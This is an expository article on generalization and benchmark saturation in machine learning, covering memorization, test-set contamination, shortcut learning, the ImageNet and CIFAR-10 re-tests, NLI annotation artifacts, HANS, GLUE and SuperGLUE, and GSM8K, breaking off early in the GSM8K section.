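# Benchmark saturation and the changing standard for generalization in machine learning

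## What generalization, memorization and benchmark saturation mean

In machine learning, generalization means doing well on cases that were not in the training data. A spam filter that recognized only the messages its developers had collected would be of little use, because future messages will be different. Programs that read X-rays or write software also have to handle new cases. Researchers therefore test systems on unseen cases, but they disagree about how different those cases must be before success counts as evidence of a general ability. This disagreement returns whenever systems get top scores on a test that people had thought was hard.

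Models are usually tested on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers and a scoring rule. On its page for Moritz Hardt's book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems summarizes the method as splitting the data into a *training set* and a *test set*, letting developers do whatever they like with the training set, and ranking their models on the test set. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable parameters, often billions, and training adjusts them until the function's outputs match the answers in the training set.

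### Training error, expected error and the gap

Write *f* for a trained model, *X* for an input and *Y* for the right answer. A loss function charges the model for its mistakes; the simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *expected error* (textbooks also call it the risk) is the average charge over every case that could turn up, weighted by how likely each is:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{loss}(f(X), Y)]$$

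*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a widely used textbook, suggests picturing this as the error on an infinite stream of further examples from the same source. Nobody can compute it, since nobody has the whole stream. The *training error* is the same average over the *n* examples in the training set *S*, and anyone with the data can compute that:

$$R_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{loss}(f(x_i), y_i)$$

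Hardt and Benjamin Recht, in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), define the *generalization gap* as the difference between the two:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{gen}}(f) = R(f) - R_S(f)$$

Expected error is therefore training error plus the generalization gap, so when training error is zero, expected error equals the gap. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a model performs well. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an untrained network, which does about equally badly on training and test data. In practice, researchers estimate the gap by subtracting test accuracy from training accuracy, as in *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (2022).

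That estimate relies on the standard theoretical assumption that training and test cases come independently from the same *distribution*. A distribution is the process that produces cases, together with the probability of each. Practitioners satisfy the assumption by splitting a single pool of data at random, and a test built this way is called a same-distribution test.

Under this assumption, a test set of moderate size measures a model's expected error accurately. If the developers chose the model without seeing the *n* test cases, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, bounds the probability that the expected error exceeds the measured error by ε or more. That probability is at most exp(−2*n*ε²). With 10,000 test questions, one can be 95% confident that the expected error is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured error.

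That guarantee requires the model to be independent of the test cases. Training error is therefore not a valid estimate, because the algorithm chose the model to fit the training examples. Test questions that have leaked into the training data are unsuitable for the same reason. The guarantee also covers only further cases from the same distribution.

### Distribution shift and shortcuts

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the process that produced the training data and the one that produces the test cases. In the formal setup of *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification* (2021), the training examples come from a distribution μ′, but the expected error that matters is an average over another distribution, μ. The learning algorithm is given a sample from μ′ but neither distribution itself. Without some assumption about how the two distributions are related,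 a low training error places no limit on the error under μ.

A toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows what can go wrong. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned where the objects were and nothing about their shapes.

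A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer on a test without requiring the skill that the test is meant to measure. Geirhos and colleagues point out that at least three rules solve the star-and-moon task on same-distribution data, namely shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No amount of same-distribution testing can distinguish these rules. Changing the size of the objects would expose a pixel-counting rule, and moving them exposes a positional one.

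The same thing happens with real data. Image classifiers that recognize cows on grass have missed cows on a beach. One network detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one depends on the observer. The training data do not determine it. So an evaluator who wants to rule out a shortcut must first think of it, then build test cases in which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers.

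### Memorization and contamination

A network can fit its training set perfectly without learning anything that applies to new data. Hardt and Recht describe an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in which the experimenters replaced every label with a random one, so the labels no longer had any relation to the pictures. The network still fit the training set, but its test error was 90%, the same as guessing at random among ten classes.

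Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, supplied a formal definition of what such a network is doing. Take a training algorithm *A*, a training set *S*, and the *i*-th example in it, with input *x* and label *y*. Train on all of *S* and record the probability that the resulting model labels the example correctly. Then remove that one example, train again from the start, and record the probability again. The memorization score is the difference:

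$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

The score uses probabilities because training involves chance, such as in the network's starting values. A score of 1 means that the model gets the example right only if it trained on it, and a score of 0 means that it would have got it right anyway. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score passes a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. He also shows that the average score over a randomly drawn training set equals, in expectation, the generalization gap, so a large gap implies a lot of memorization.

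Feldman argues that accuracy often requires memorization. Many natural datasets have a long tail, with a few common kinds of example and many rare ones, such as an unusual bird photographed from an unusual angle. Some rare kinds will appear in the training set exactly once. From a single example, the algorithm cannot tell whether it is seeing an outlier that will never recur or a rare kind that will appear again in the test set, so it must memorize both to be sure of retaining the rare kind. In Feldman's numerical illustration, 50,000 samples are drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. About 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind, and an algorithm that does not fit them is about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best achievable.

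Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for the effect in real networks. Because training involves chance, estimating the memorization score directly requires many retrainings per example, or millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000. They instead trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and compared the models trained on a given picture with those that were not. About 32% of the training pictures had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Removing these from training lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), also finds support for the theory in language tasks, but says it is unclear how far the theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets.

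The concern with benchmark scores is narrower than memorization in general. It is *contamination*, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants of them in the training data. Feldman's score is unsuitable for detecting contamination, because if the training set contains two copies of a question, removing one changes nothing and the score is zero, even if the model has stored the answer. For benchmarks, memorization therefore has to mean answering a case correctly only because that case, or something very close to it, was in the training data.

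*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of duplicates of test items. Exact duplicates reproduce a test item verbatim apart from formatting. Semantic duplicates pose the same underlying problem in different words or code, so that learning to solve one suffices to solve the other. Developers normally filter their training data by looking for matching strings of text. When the researchers ran published filters on the semantic duplicates they had found, no single method removed more than 6.5% of them.

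### A table of sums and a program that adds

Addition is a convenient test of these definitions. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99. Suppose one system is a table that stores the sums of 9,000 of these pairs and returns nothing for any other input, and another is a short program that adds.

| Test | Table of 9,000 sums | Program that adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs drawn at random from all 10,000 | about 90% | 100% |
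| The 1,000 pairs missing from the table | 0% | 100% |
| Pairs of three-digit numbers | 0% | 100% |

The table contains nine in ten of the possible pairs and has no answer for the rest, so its training error is zero and its expected error on random pairs is 10%. A gap of 10 points would be unremarkable for many image classifiers, so a test on random pairs makes the table look like a decent if imperfect adder. A test on only the missing pairs would show that it can't add them. If someone fills in the remaining 1,000 pairs, the table matches the program exactly on numbers up to 99, and only a test on larger numbers can distinguish the two.

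Feldman's score does separate the table from the program. Every pair in the table scores 1, since deleting the entry deletes the answer, and every pair scores 0 for the program. The rule that average memorization equals the gap, which is only 0.1 here, applies to training sets drawn at random with repeats, so the table's average of 1 does not contradict it. Collecting 9,000 distinct pairs takes about 23,000 random draws, and only about one draw in ten is the sole copy of its pair. The rest score 0, so the average is about 0.1, which matches the gap.

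Real models rarely only generalize or only memorize. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, a 2026 study of language models (networks trained to continue text), found that they can switch suddenly between general procedures and memorized patterns during training. It attributes these switches to the two competing for limited capacity inside the network.

### New to whom, and how new?

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. *System-centric* generalization covers situations new to the system, while *developer-aware* generalization covers situations new to both the system and its developers. Chollet would not say that the adding program generalizes in either sense, despite its perfect score, because its developer knew the rule for every pair of numbers and built it in, so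 no case could be unexpected. He treats a sorting algorithm with a proof of correctness the same way. A network that learned addition from 9,000 examples and then handled three-digit numbers would at least generalize in the system-centric sense.

The distinction matters because a developer can study a test and program the solution into a machine, in which case a high score reflects the developer's intelligence. Chollet notes that programmers have done this with intelligence tests designed for humans, by solving the abstract form of the puzzles themselves and coding the solution.

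He sorts systems into four levels. The adding program belongs to the lowest, *absence of generalization*. *Local generalization* is the handling of new points from a known distribution, after dense sampling of examples, for one task or a well-defined set of tasks; telling unseen photographs of cats from unseen photographs of dogs is his example, and same-distribution tests measure this and no more. *Broad generalization* covers a whole category of tasks and environments without further human help, including situations the creators could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee would have it. Chollet thought in 2019 that arguably no system did. *Extreme generalization* is the handling of entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before, and the only examples he could name were biological. When the range of tasks is the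 range of human experience, he calls it generality. (Behind the scheme lies his view of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.)

In *Does "generalization" generalize?*, an undated post about what to evaluate in 2026, Shashwat Goel (writing as shash42) wants to treat generalization as continuous instead of dividing it into fixed categories. He defines it as how far a system can correctly extrapolate from what it has seen, which makes "out of distribution" a matter of degree. This distance varies with the question, with how far the question lies from the training data, and with how hard the developers have optimized for similar questions.

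Language models cope with new phrasings and misspellings, so keeping the exact questions and answers out of training no longer protects a test. Developers can also pay for almost any kind of data they can describe, train a model on it by rewarding right answers, and use models to rework existing data into the desired form. Goel concludes that a description of a test's distribution is now enough to optimize for it. A *private test set*, whose questions the organizers withhold from the public, would then hide the questions but not what kind of questions they are. The same holds for a *semi-private* set, which outside companies see only while their models are being tested. Writing new questions of the same kind does not help either, because the distribution itself has to drift unpredictably.

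Chollet had already objected to benchmarks that bundle many tasks together, because developers knew the tasks in advance and could practise for them. Goel extends the objection to kinds of task that developers know in advance. The concern is *knowledge coverage*, which is how densely a model's training data covers the kind of task in the test. If coverage is dense enough, a question that nobody has seen before may still be an easy interpolation between questions the model was trained on.

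Spiesberger and colleagues ran experiments that bear on Goel's post, which contains none. They trained Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the half the model had not trained on. In a further run, the reworded items made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the researchers' estimate of the natural rate, and scores on the unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points. The first kind of training did not improve scores on TrueDetective, a related benchmark. The researchers use the term *shallow generalization* for gains that extend to unseen items in the same benchmark but not to other benchmarks. The model was small, and the effect varied between benchmarks. Olmo 3 also scored barely above chance on TrueDetective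 before this training, so the lack of improvement there is weaker evidence than the gain on MuSR. That gain is what one would expect if Goel's argument is right.

A practical weakness of his proposal is that it requires a way to measure distance. *The Generalization Spectrum*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, offers one for experiments in which the experimenter controls the training data. For each training example, it constructs a series of test variants at increasing distance, beginning with plain recall. When a commercial model's training data are secret, nobody outside the company can say how far a given question is from those data. Chollet's levels instead require only a judgement about what the developers could have anticipated, though outsiders may find that hard to make too.

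### What a score measures, and when it stops measuring

Goel also counts work done after the question arrives as optimization. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Writing this chain is one form of *test-time computation*, the computing a system does after it receives a question. Another is making many attempts and choosing among them. In *test-time training*, the system updates its weights (its adjustable parameters) on the examples supplied with a test task before it answers.

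Almost all models take complicated tests through a *harness*, the software that gives the model the task, stores its notes or memory, and carries out its actions. The same model can score differently with a different harness or computing budget, so a published score reflects the combination of all three.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as *saturated* when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's ceiling. Suppose two models score 99.0% and 99.3% on 1,000 questions, making ten and seven mistakes respectively. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 0.8 points, so the test cannot rank them. Akhtar and colleagues infer the ceiling from the best observed scores rather than assuming it is 100%. They leave human performance out of the definition because models may pass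 the human level and still differ measurably from one another.

Akhtar and colleagues call it *stagnation* when the leading models' scores are indistinguishable but far from the ceiling. If five models all score about 30%, they have not solved the benchmark, and a new kind of model may score much higher. Stagnation can be hard to distinguish from saturation in practice, because good estimates of the ceiling and of the noise in the scores are rare.

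They add that saturation is not necessarily bad, because the task can be regarded as solved if the benchmark was valid. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and it cannot be determined from scores alone. For example, a table of all 10,000 sums would get the same perfect score on a test of adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99 as a program that can add.

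## Held-out test sets in image recognition and sentence inference

Through the 2010s, the standard evidence that a model generalized was a high score on test data drawn from the same distribution as its training data. Researchers in two fields later checked how much those scores showed about generalization. In image recognition, they rebuilt the most heavily used test sets from scratch. In sentence inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, they looked for ways to score well without doing the task.

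### Networks that can memorize anything

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran the random-label experiment on CIFAR-10 that Hardt and Recht describe in their textbook, along with several variants. They trained standard image classifiers once on the true labels and once on random ones, keeping the network, the training algorithm and its settings the same. The table gives accuracies without *regularization*, a family of techniques that discourage a network from fitting noise, for instance by penalizing large weights.

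| Network and dataset | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Plain three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53% / 59.80% | 95.20% / 0.11% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. When the researchers scrambled only some of the labels, the networks still fit the training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of scrambled labels. The networks had evidently learned the pattern in the correct labels and memorized the scrambled ones.

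The result was a problem for the usual explanation of small generalization gaps, which was that the model is too simple to memorize its training data. Learning theory has several measures of this simplicity. One of them, *Rademacher complexity*, is based on how closely the best function *h* in a class *H* can match labels σ that coin flips have set to +1 or −1:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\left[\sup_{h\in H}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

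A class that can match any labels has a complexity of 1, the maximum, and the theory then gives no useful limit on the gap. Zhang and colleagues argue that their networks are close to this value. They also prove that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* examples described by *d* numbers each. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped as in the experiment, that is about 102,000 weights, far fewer than the 1.65 million in the small Inception network.

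Yet the same Inception network had a gap between training and test accuracy of about 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones. An explanation based only on the network and the training procedure would predict the same gap in both cases, so the explanation must also involve the data. A network that can memorize its whole training set may still learn a pattern when the labels contain one.

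Zhang and colleagues conclude that regularization helps networks generalize but is not the fundamental reason they do. Without it, the small Inception network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by 18 points to 59.80%, which is still far above chance. The researchers also considered whether the training algorithm itself tends to find simple solutions. It does for linear models, where the standard algorithm, started from zero, ends at the solution with the smallest weights among all those that fit the data. But small weights did not predict accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one preprocessing step halved the test error while the size of the solution's weights rose from 220 to 390.

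Theorists were still working on the puzzle almost ten years later. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers the proposal that networks, despite their many parameters, effectively choose from a simple class of functions. If they did, the gap between training error and expected error would be small even with random labels. Random labels force a high expected error, so training error would have to be high too, but in the experiment it was close to zero.

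### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2018, researchers had been using the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. They tried many designs and settings, kept the ones that scored best, and built on them. The statistical guarantee for a test set does not cover models chosen by their scores on it. Many people suspected that some of the reported progress was overfitting to those images.

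In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new CIFAR-10 test images and found that accuracies were 4 to 10 points lower than on the original test set. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew images from the same larger collection that its creators had used, matched the mix of search keywords within each class, and had two graduate students do the labeling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then selected the images that showed a given class from grids of 48. The new test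 sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

| Model | Original test set | New test set | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 → 27 |
| CIFAR-10: random features (predates deep networks) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
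| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

Every model did worse, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split the increase in error into three parts. Let *S* be the old test set and *S′* the new one, *D* and *D′* the distributions behind them, and *L* a model's error:

$$L_{S'} - L_S = (L_{S'} - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_D) + (L_D - L_S)$$

The first part is chance variation in which new images were drawn. With 10,000 of them, it is about one point either way, far too little to explain the drop. The second is any systematic difference between the old and new images. The third is the effect of reuse, or how much tuning on the old images has made the error measured on them look too low.

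A single model's scores can't separate the second part from the third, but a long series of models can. Later models come after more rounds of tuning, so if reuse were the cause, they should have lost the most, and gains on the old images should have shrunk on the new ones. The opposite happened. On CIFAR-10 the relation between the two accuracies was close to a straight line:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}} = 1.69\cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{orig}} - 72.7\%$$

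Two models that scored 90% and 95% on the old test would score about 79.4% and 87.9% on the new one, so a 5-point lead would grow to 8.5 points. On ImageNet, each additional point on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one. The order of the models hardly changed on either dataset, even though nobody had tuned the models on the new images.

The line is steep partly because accuracy is measured in percentage points. The error rate of the best CIFAR-10 model nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the random-features model nearly doubled. It is therefore debatable whether the better models were also more robust. The argument against overfitting does not depend on that claim, because it requires only that the later models kept their lead.

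This argument has one gap, which Recht and colleagues acknowledge. If any amount of test-set reuse led to about the same drop in score for every model, the ranking would survive and later models would still look better. Ruling this out would probably require a second test set drawn at random from the original pool and kept hidden for years. They knew of no such test set for either dataset.

They suspect that the new images were slightly harder. To see how much the selection step matters, they made three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of photographs. All three contained correctly labeled images but differed in how often workers had selected those images for their class.

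| Version of the new test set | Average share of workers selecting an image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Every image selected by at least 70% | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Most often selected images | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy varied by 14 points depending on the version, about as much as it varied among all the convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. But the choice of version does not fully explain the drop. The original images had an average selection rate of 0.71, so the matched version should have been no harder, yet accuracy on it was almost 12 points lower. Either the images differed in some other way or the estimated rates, which for some images came from as few as ten workers, were too noisy for a good match. In a small check on CIFAR-10, people, unlike the models, had about the same average accuracy on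 old and new images, even on those that were hardest for the models.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while rankings hold, and stress that it is only an illustration. Suppose each image has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Model *j* has a skill *s<sub>j</sub>*, and it is more likely to get an image right the further its skill exceeds the difficulty. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, its accuracy works out as:

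$$\alpha_j = \Phi\left(\frac{s_j-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

A harder test set has a larger μ, which lowers every model's accuracy but doesn't change their order by skill. On this account, a score of "83% on ImageNet" depends on how the photographs were chosen as well as on the model, so a claim of human-level accuracy based on it may not hold for photographs chosen differently. A claim that one model is better than another is much more likely to hold.

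### Rare examples worth memorizing

If Feldman's long-tail theory is right, some memorized training images should each improve accuracy on particular test images of the same rare kind. To find such pairs, Feldman and Zhang computed the *influence* of a training image on a test image, which is the model's chance of classifying the test image correctly when trained with the training image, minus its chance when trained without it. Feldman's memorization score is the same subtraction for the training image itself. They then listed the pairs in which the network had memorized the training image and that image substantially influenced the test image.

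In CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 of the 10,000 test images. For 774 of those test images, only one training image had a substantial influence. They then deleted the training images in these pairs, at most about a thousand of the 50,000, and retrained. Average test accuracy over 100 runs fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss, so memorizing the deleted images had helped almost exclusively with the test images paired with them.

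Some of this help came from contaminated test images. The pairs with the highest influence were nearly always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which CIFAR-100 contains in large numbers. A test image with a near-copy in the training set is contaminated, even if the overlap is accidental. But more than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and in most of these the two images looked very similar without coming from the same series. In those cases, one stored example had let the network recognize a different picture of the same unusual kind. In MNIST, where the digits vary little, the researchers found only 35 pairs.

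A better test would therefore not always expose memorization as a defect. Feldman and Zhang add that techniques that limit memorization will reduce accuracy most on under-represented groups.

### Answering without the first sentence

The sentence datasets had a worse problem, which came from the way people wrote them. In *natural language inference*, a system takes a *premise* and a *hypothesis* and classifies the hypothesis, given the premise, as definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral), or definitely false (contradiction). For two large datasets, SNLI (2015) and MultiNLI (2018), crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type.

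Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, though the labels should be hard to predict without the premises. The classifier chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI's test questions, and for 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 35%.

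The crowd workers had written their sentences in predictable ways. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Workers often used negation to contradict a premise, so words like "nobody" and "no" were signs of contradiction. So were "sleeping", which rules out nearly any activity, and "cat", probably because so many of the photographs used for SNLI showed dogs. Vague words such as "animal" and "outdoors" suggested entailment. The sample answer in SNLI's instructions contained both words, and Gururangan and colleagues think it probably primed the workers. Length was also a clue, since neutral hypotheses tended to be long and entailed ones short.

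These clues are shortcuts, and a random split puts them in both the training and test sets. The problem extended beyond SNLI and MultiNLI. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and colleagues found in 2018 that classifiers given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of ten inference datasets.

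To test how far models given both sentences relied on the clues, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set into questions that their hypothesis-only classifier got right ("easy") and questions it got wrong ("hard"). The best of the three models they tested scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. On MultiNLI the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that the models rely heavily on the clues and that the field had overestimated its progress. That seems fair, though the hard scores also show that the models use the premise, since the hypothesis-only classifier scores zero on those questions by construction.

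Deleting the easy questions from the training data would not solve the problem. For example, removing every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would become a clue to those labels.

### HANS and the word-overlap shortcut

A model that reads both sentences can still take a shortcut by comparing their words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had picked up the rule "if all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, answer entailment". The rule fails on this pair:

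- Premise: The actor was paid by the judge.
- Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

The same rule gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor". In MultiNLI's training set, 2,158 examples support the rule and 261 contradict it, so training on that set did little to discourage it.

McCoy and colleagues used sentence templates to build a test called HANS, which has 30,000 sentence pairs. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of them, so guessing would score 50%. HANS covers the general word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. Under one of these, a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The senator near the lawyer danced" would imply "The lawyer danced". Under the other, a premise implies any complete clause within it, so "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" would imply "The actor slept".

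They tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The strongest was BERT, a language model first trained on a very large body of general text. They then retrained each model with 30,000 extra examples built from the same templates as HANS, none of which appeared in HANS. BERT's results before and after were as follows.

| Test | BERT trained on MultiNLI | BERT with HANS-like examples added |
|---|---|---|
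| MultiNLI test set | 84.1% | 84.4% |
| HANS, hypothesis follows (three rules) | 95%, 99%, 98% | 100% |
| HANS, word-overlap rule fails | 16% | 100% |
| HANS, run-of-words rule fails | 4% | 100% |
| HANS, clause rule fails | 16% | 100% |

Before retraining, the other three models did about as badly as BERT or worse. Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76%, but their errors differed from the models' in that their accuracy was almost the same whether or not the hypothesis followed from the premise. Three people with linguistics training averaged 97%.

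The first row is the strongest evidence against same-distribution testing. The two versions of BERT behave in opposite ways on thousands of simple sentences, but their scores on the MultiNLI test set differ by only 0.3 points.

A perfect score after retraining might mean only that BERT had learned the templates, so McCoy and colleagues also tested it on sentence types they had left out of the extra examples. BERT generalized to some of these, but after training on passive sentences where the hypothesis did not follow, its accuracy on passives where the hypothesis did follow fell from 100% to 0%. On a separate dataset of comparisons ("the cat is not more nasty than the dog"), retraining raised accuracy on short pairs that break the overlap rule from 28% to 73%, but on long ones only from 26% to 33%. This resembles, in a milder form, what Spiesberger and colleagues called shallow generalization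 in 2026.

### GLUE and SuperGLUE

MultiNLI was also one of nine tasks in GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a benchmark released in 2018 that combined the results into a single score and kept its test answers private. GLUE's creators presented it as a general-purpose evaluation of language understanding. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a critique of such claims, describes how GLUE became a marker of progress for the whole field.

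*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports very fast progress on the earlier GLUE benchmark. The best baseline without pretraining on general text scored 63.7, OpenAI's first GPT model 72.8, and BERT 80.2. By early July 2019 the leading score was 88.4, above the human estimate of 87.1, which was based on people without expert training.

Models had a higher average score than people on GLUE, but they beat the human estimate on only four of the nine tasks. They also did much worse than people on GLUE's diagnostic set, which consists of sentence pairs that experts wrote to isolate particular features of language, such as double negation. On a correlation scale where 1 is perfect, models scored 0.42 and people 0.80, and on some features the models did no better than chance. Wang and colleagues concluded that GLUE could no longer measure progress toward its own goal, even though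 that goal was still a long way off.

GLUE's replacement, SuperGLUE, appeared in May 2019. It had eight tasks, two of them the hardest in GLUE and the others chosen from about 30 proposals. In one task, the system reads a sentence such as "My body cast a shadow over the grass" and picks the more likely cause from two options. People scored an estimated 89.8 overall, and the best BERT baseline scored 71.5. The largest difference was on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. People scored 100%, while BERT scored 64.3%, slightly below the score from always giving the most common answer. Each user could submit at most two sets of answers a day and six a month, to limit the kind of test-set reuse that had raised concerns about ImageNet.

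The 18-point gap arose partly because Wang and colleagues had run BERT on the candidate tasks and dropped those that were too easy for it. SuperGLUE was harder than GLUE but kept its basic standard for generalization, since each task still had its own training set with questions of the same kind as the test.

### Questions written to defeat current models

Benchmarks were wearing out faster and faster. NLP News' *The Evolving Landscape of LLM Evaluation* reproduces a chart from 2021 on which models took more than 20 years to pass human performance on MNIST and on Switchboard, a speech-recognition benchmark. For GLUE and for SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, it took one or two years. (The post calls this saturation, a looser use of the word than that of Akhtar and colleagues.)

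*Dynabench* (2021) proposed abandoning fixed test sets. It describes an open-source website where people try to write questions that a leading current model gets wrong. The questions become data for training and testing later models, and a new round then begins with a stronger model. This process was meant to speed up progress as well as measure it.

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) had already applied the method to sentence inference, in three rounds. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, was trained on the roughly 163,000 examples from these rounds and scored 71.3%, 43.3% and 43.0% on their test sets. A version given only the hypotheses scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%, so including the premise raised accuracy by only 0.7 points in the second round and 1.5 in the third. The same training gave RoBERTa about 86% on MultiNLI, as good as BERT achieved with 943,000 examples from SNLI and MultiNLI, so poor training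 data was not the cause. The paper concludes that the later questions were too difficult for the best models of the time.

A hypothesis-only score of 42% suggests that the writers left some clues in the hypotheses even while trying to trick a model, since guessing would score about 33% if the three labels were equally common. Low scores are also harder to interpret when people have chosen the questions because a model fails on them. They show that people can find such failures, but not how often the model would fail on sentences that weren't chosen for that purpose. Scores from different rounds are hard to compare as well, because each round is a different test. Any benchmark that follows Goel's advice and lets its distribution drift would have the same problem.

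## School mathematics: GSM8K and its rewritten versions

In sentence inference, researchers found that models had picked up clues left by the people who wrote the questions. Large language models raised another concern, contamination, because they train on text from much of the internet, which may include the test questions. Researchers often looked for contamination using GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K), a set of about 8,500 arithmetic word problems. Some wrote new problems to match the old ones, and others changed the names, numbers or wording of existing problems and checked whether models still got them right.

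### What GSM8K contains and how scores rose

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) presented GSM8K as a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning. People wrote the problems, which take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party, and the solver must find how many cans are left after six people drink three, four or five each. A bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

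The arithmetic is easy, so the difficulty lies mostly in interpreting the question and getting every step right. A language model writes its solution piece by piece, and the models of 2021 had no way to correct a mistake once they had written it. A model that got each step right 90% of the time would solve only about 43% of eight-step problems. Cobbe and colleagues avoided problems that shared a template or differed only in superficial details, so that a model could not do well on the test by adapting solutions to near-identical training problems.

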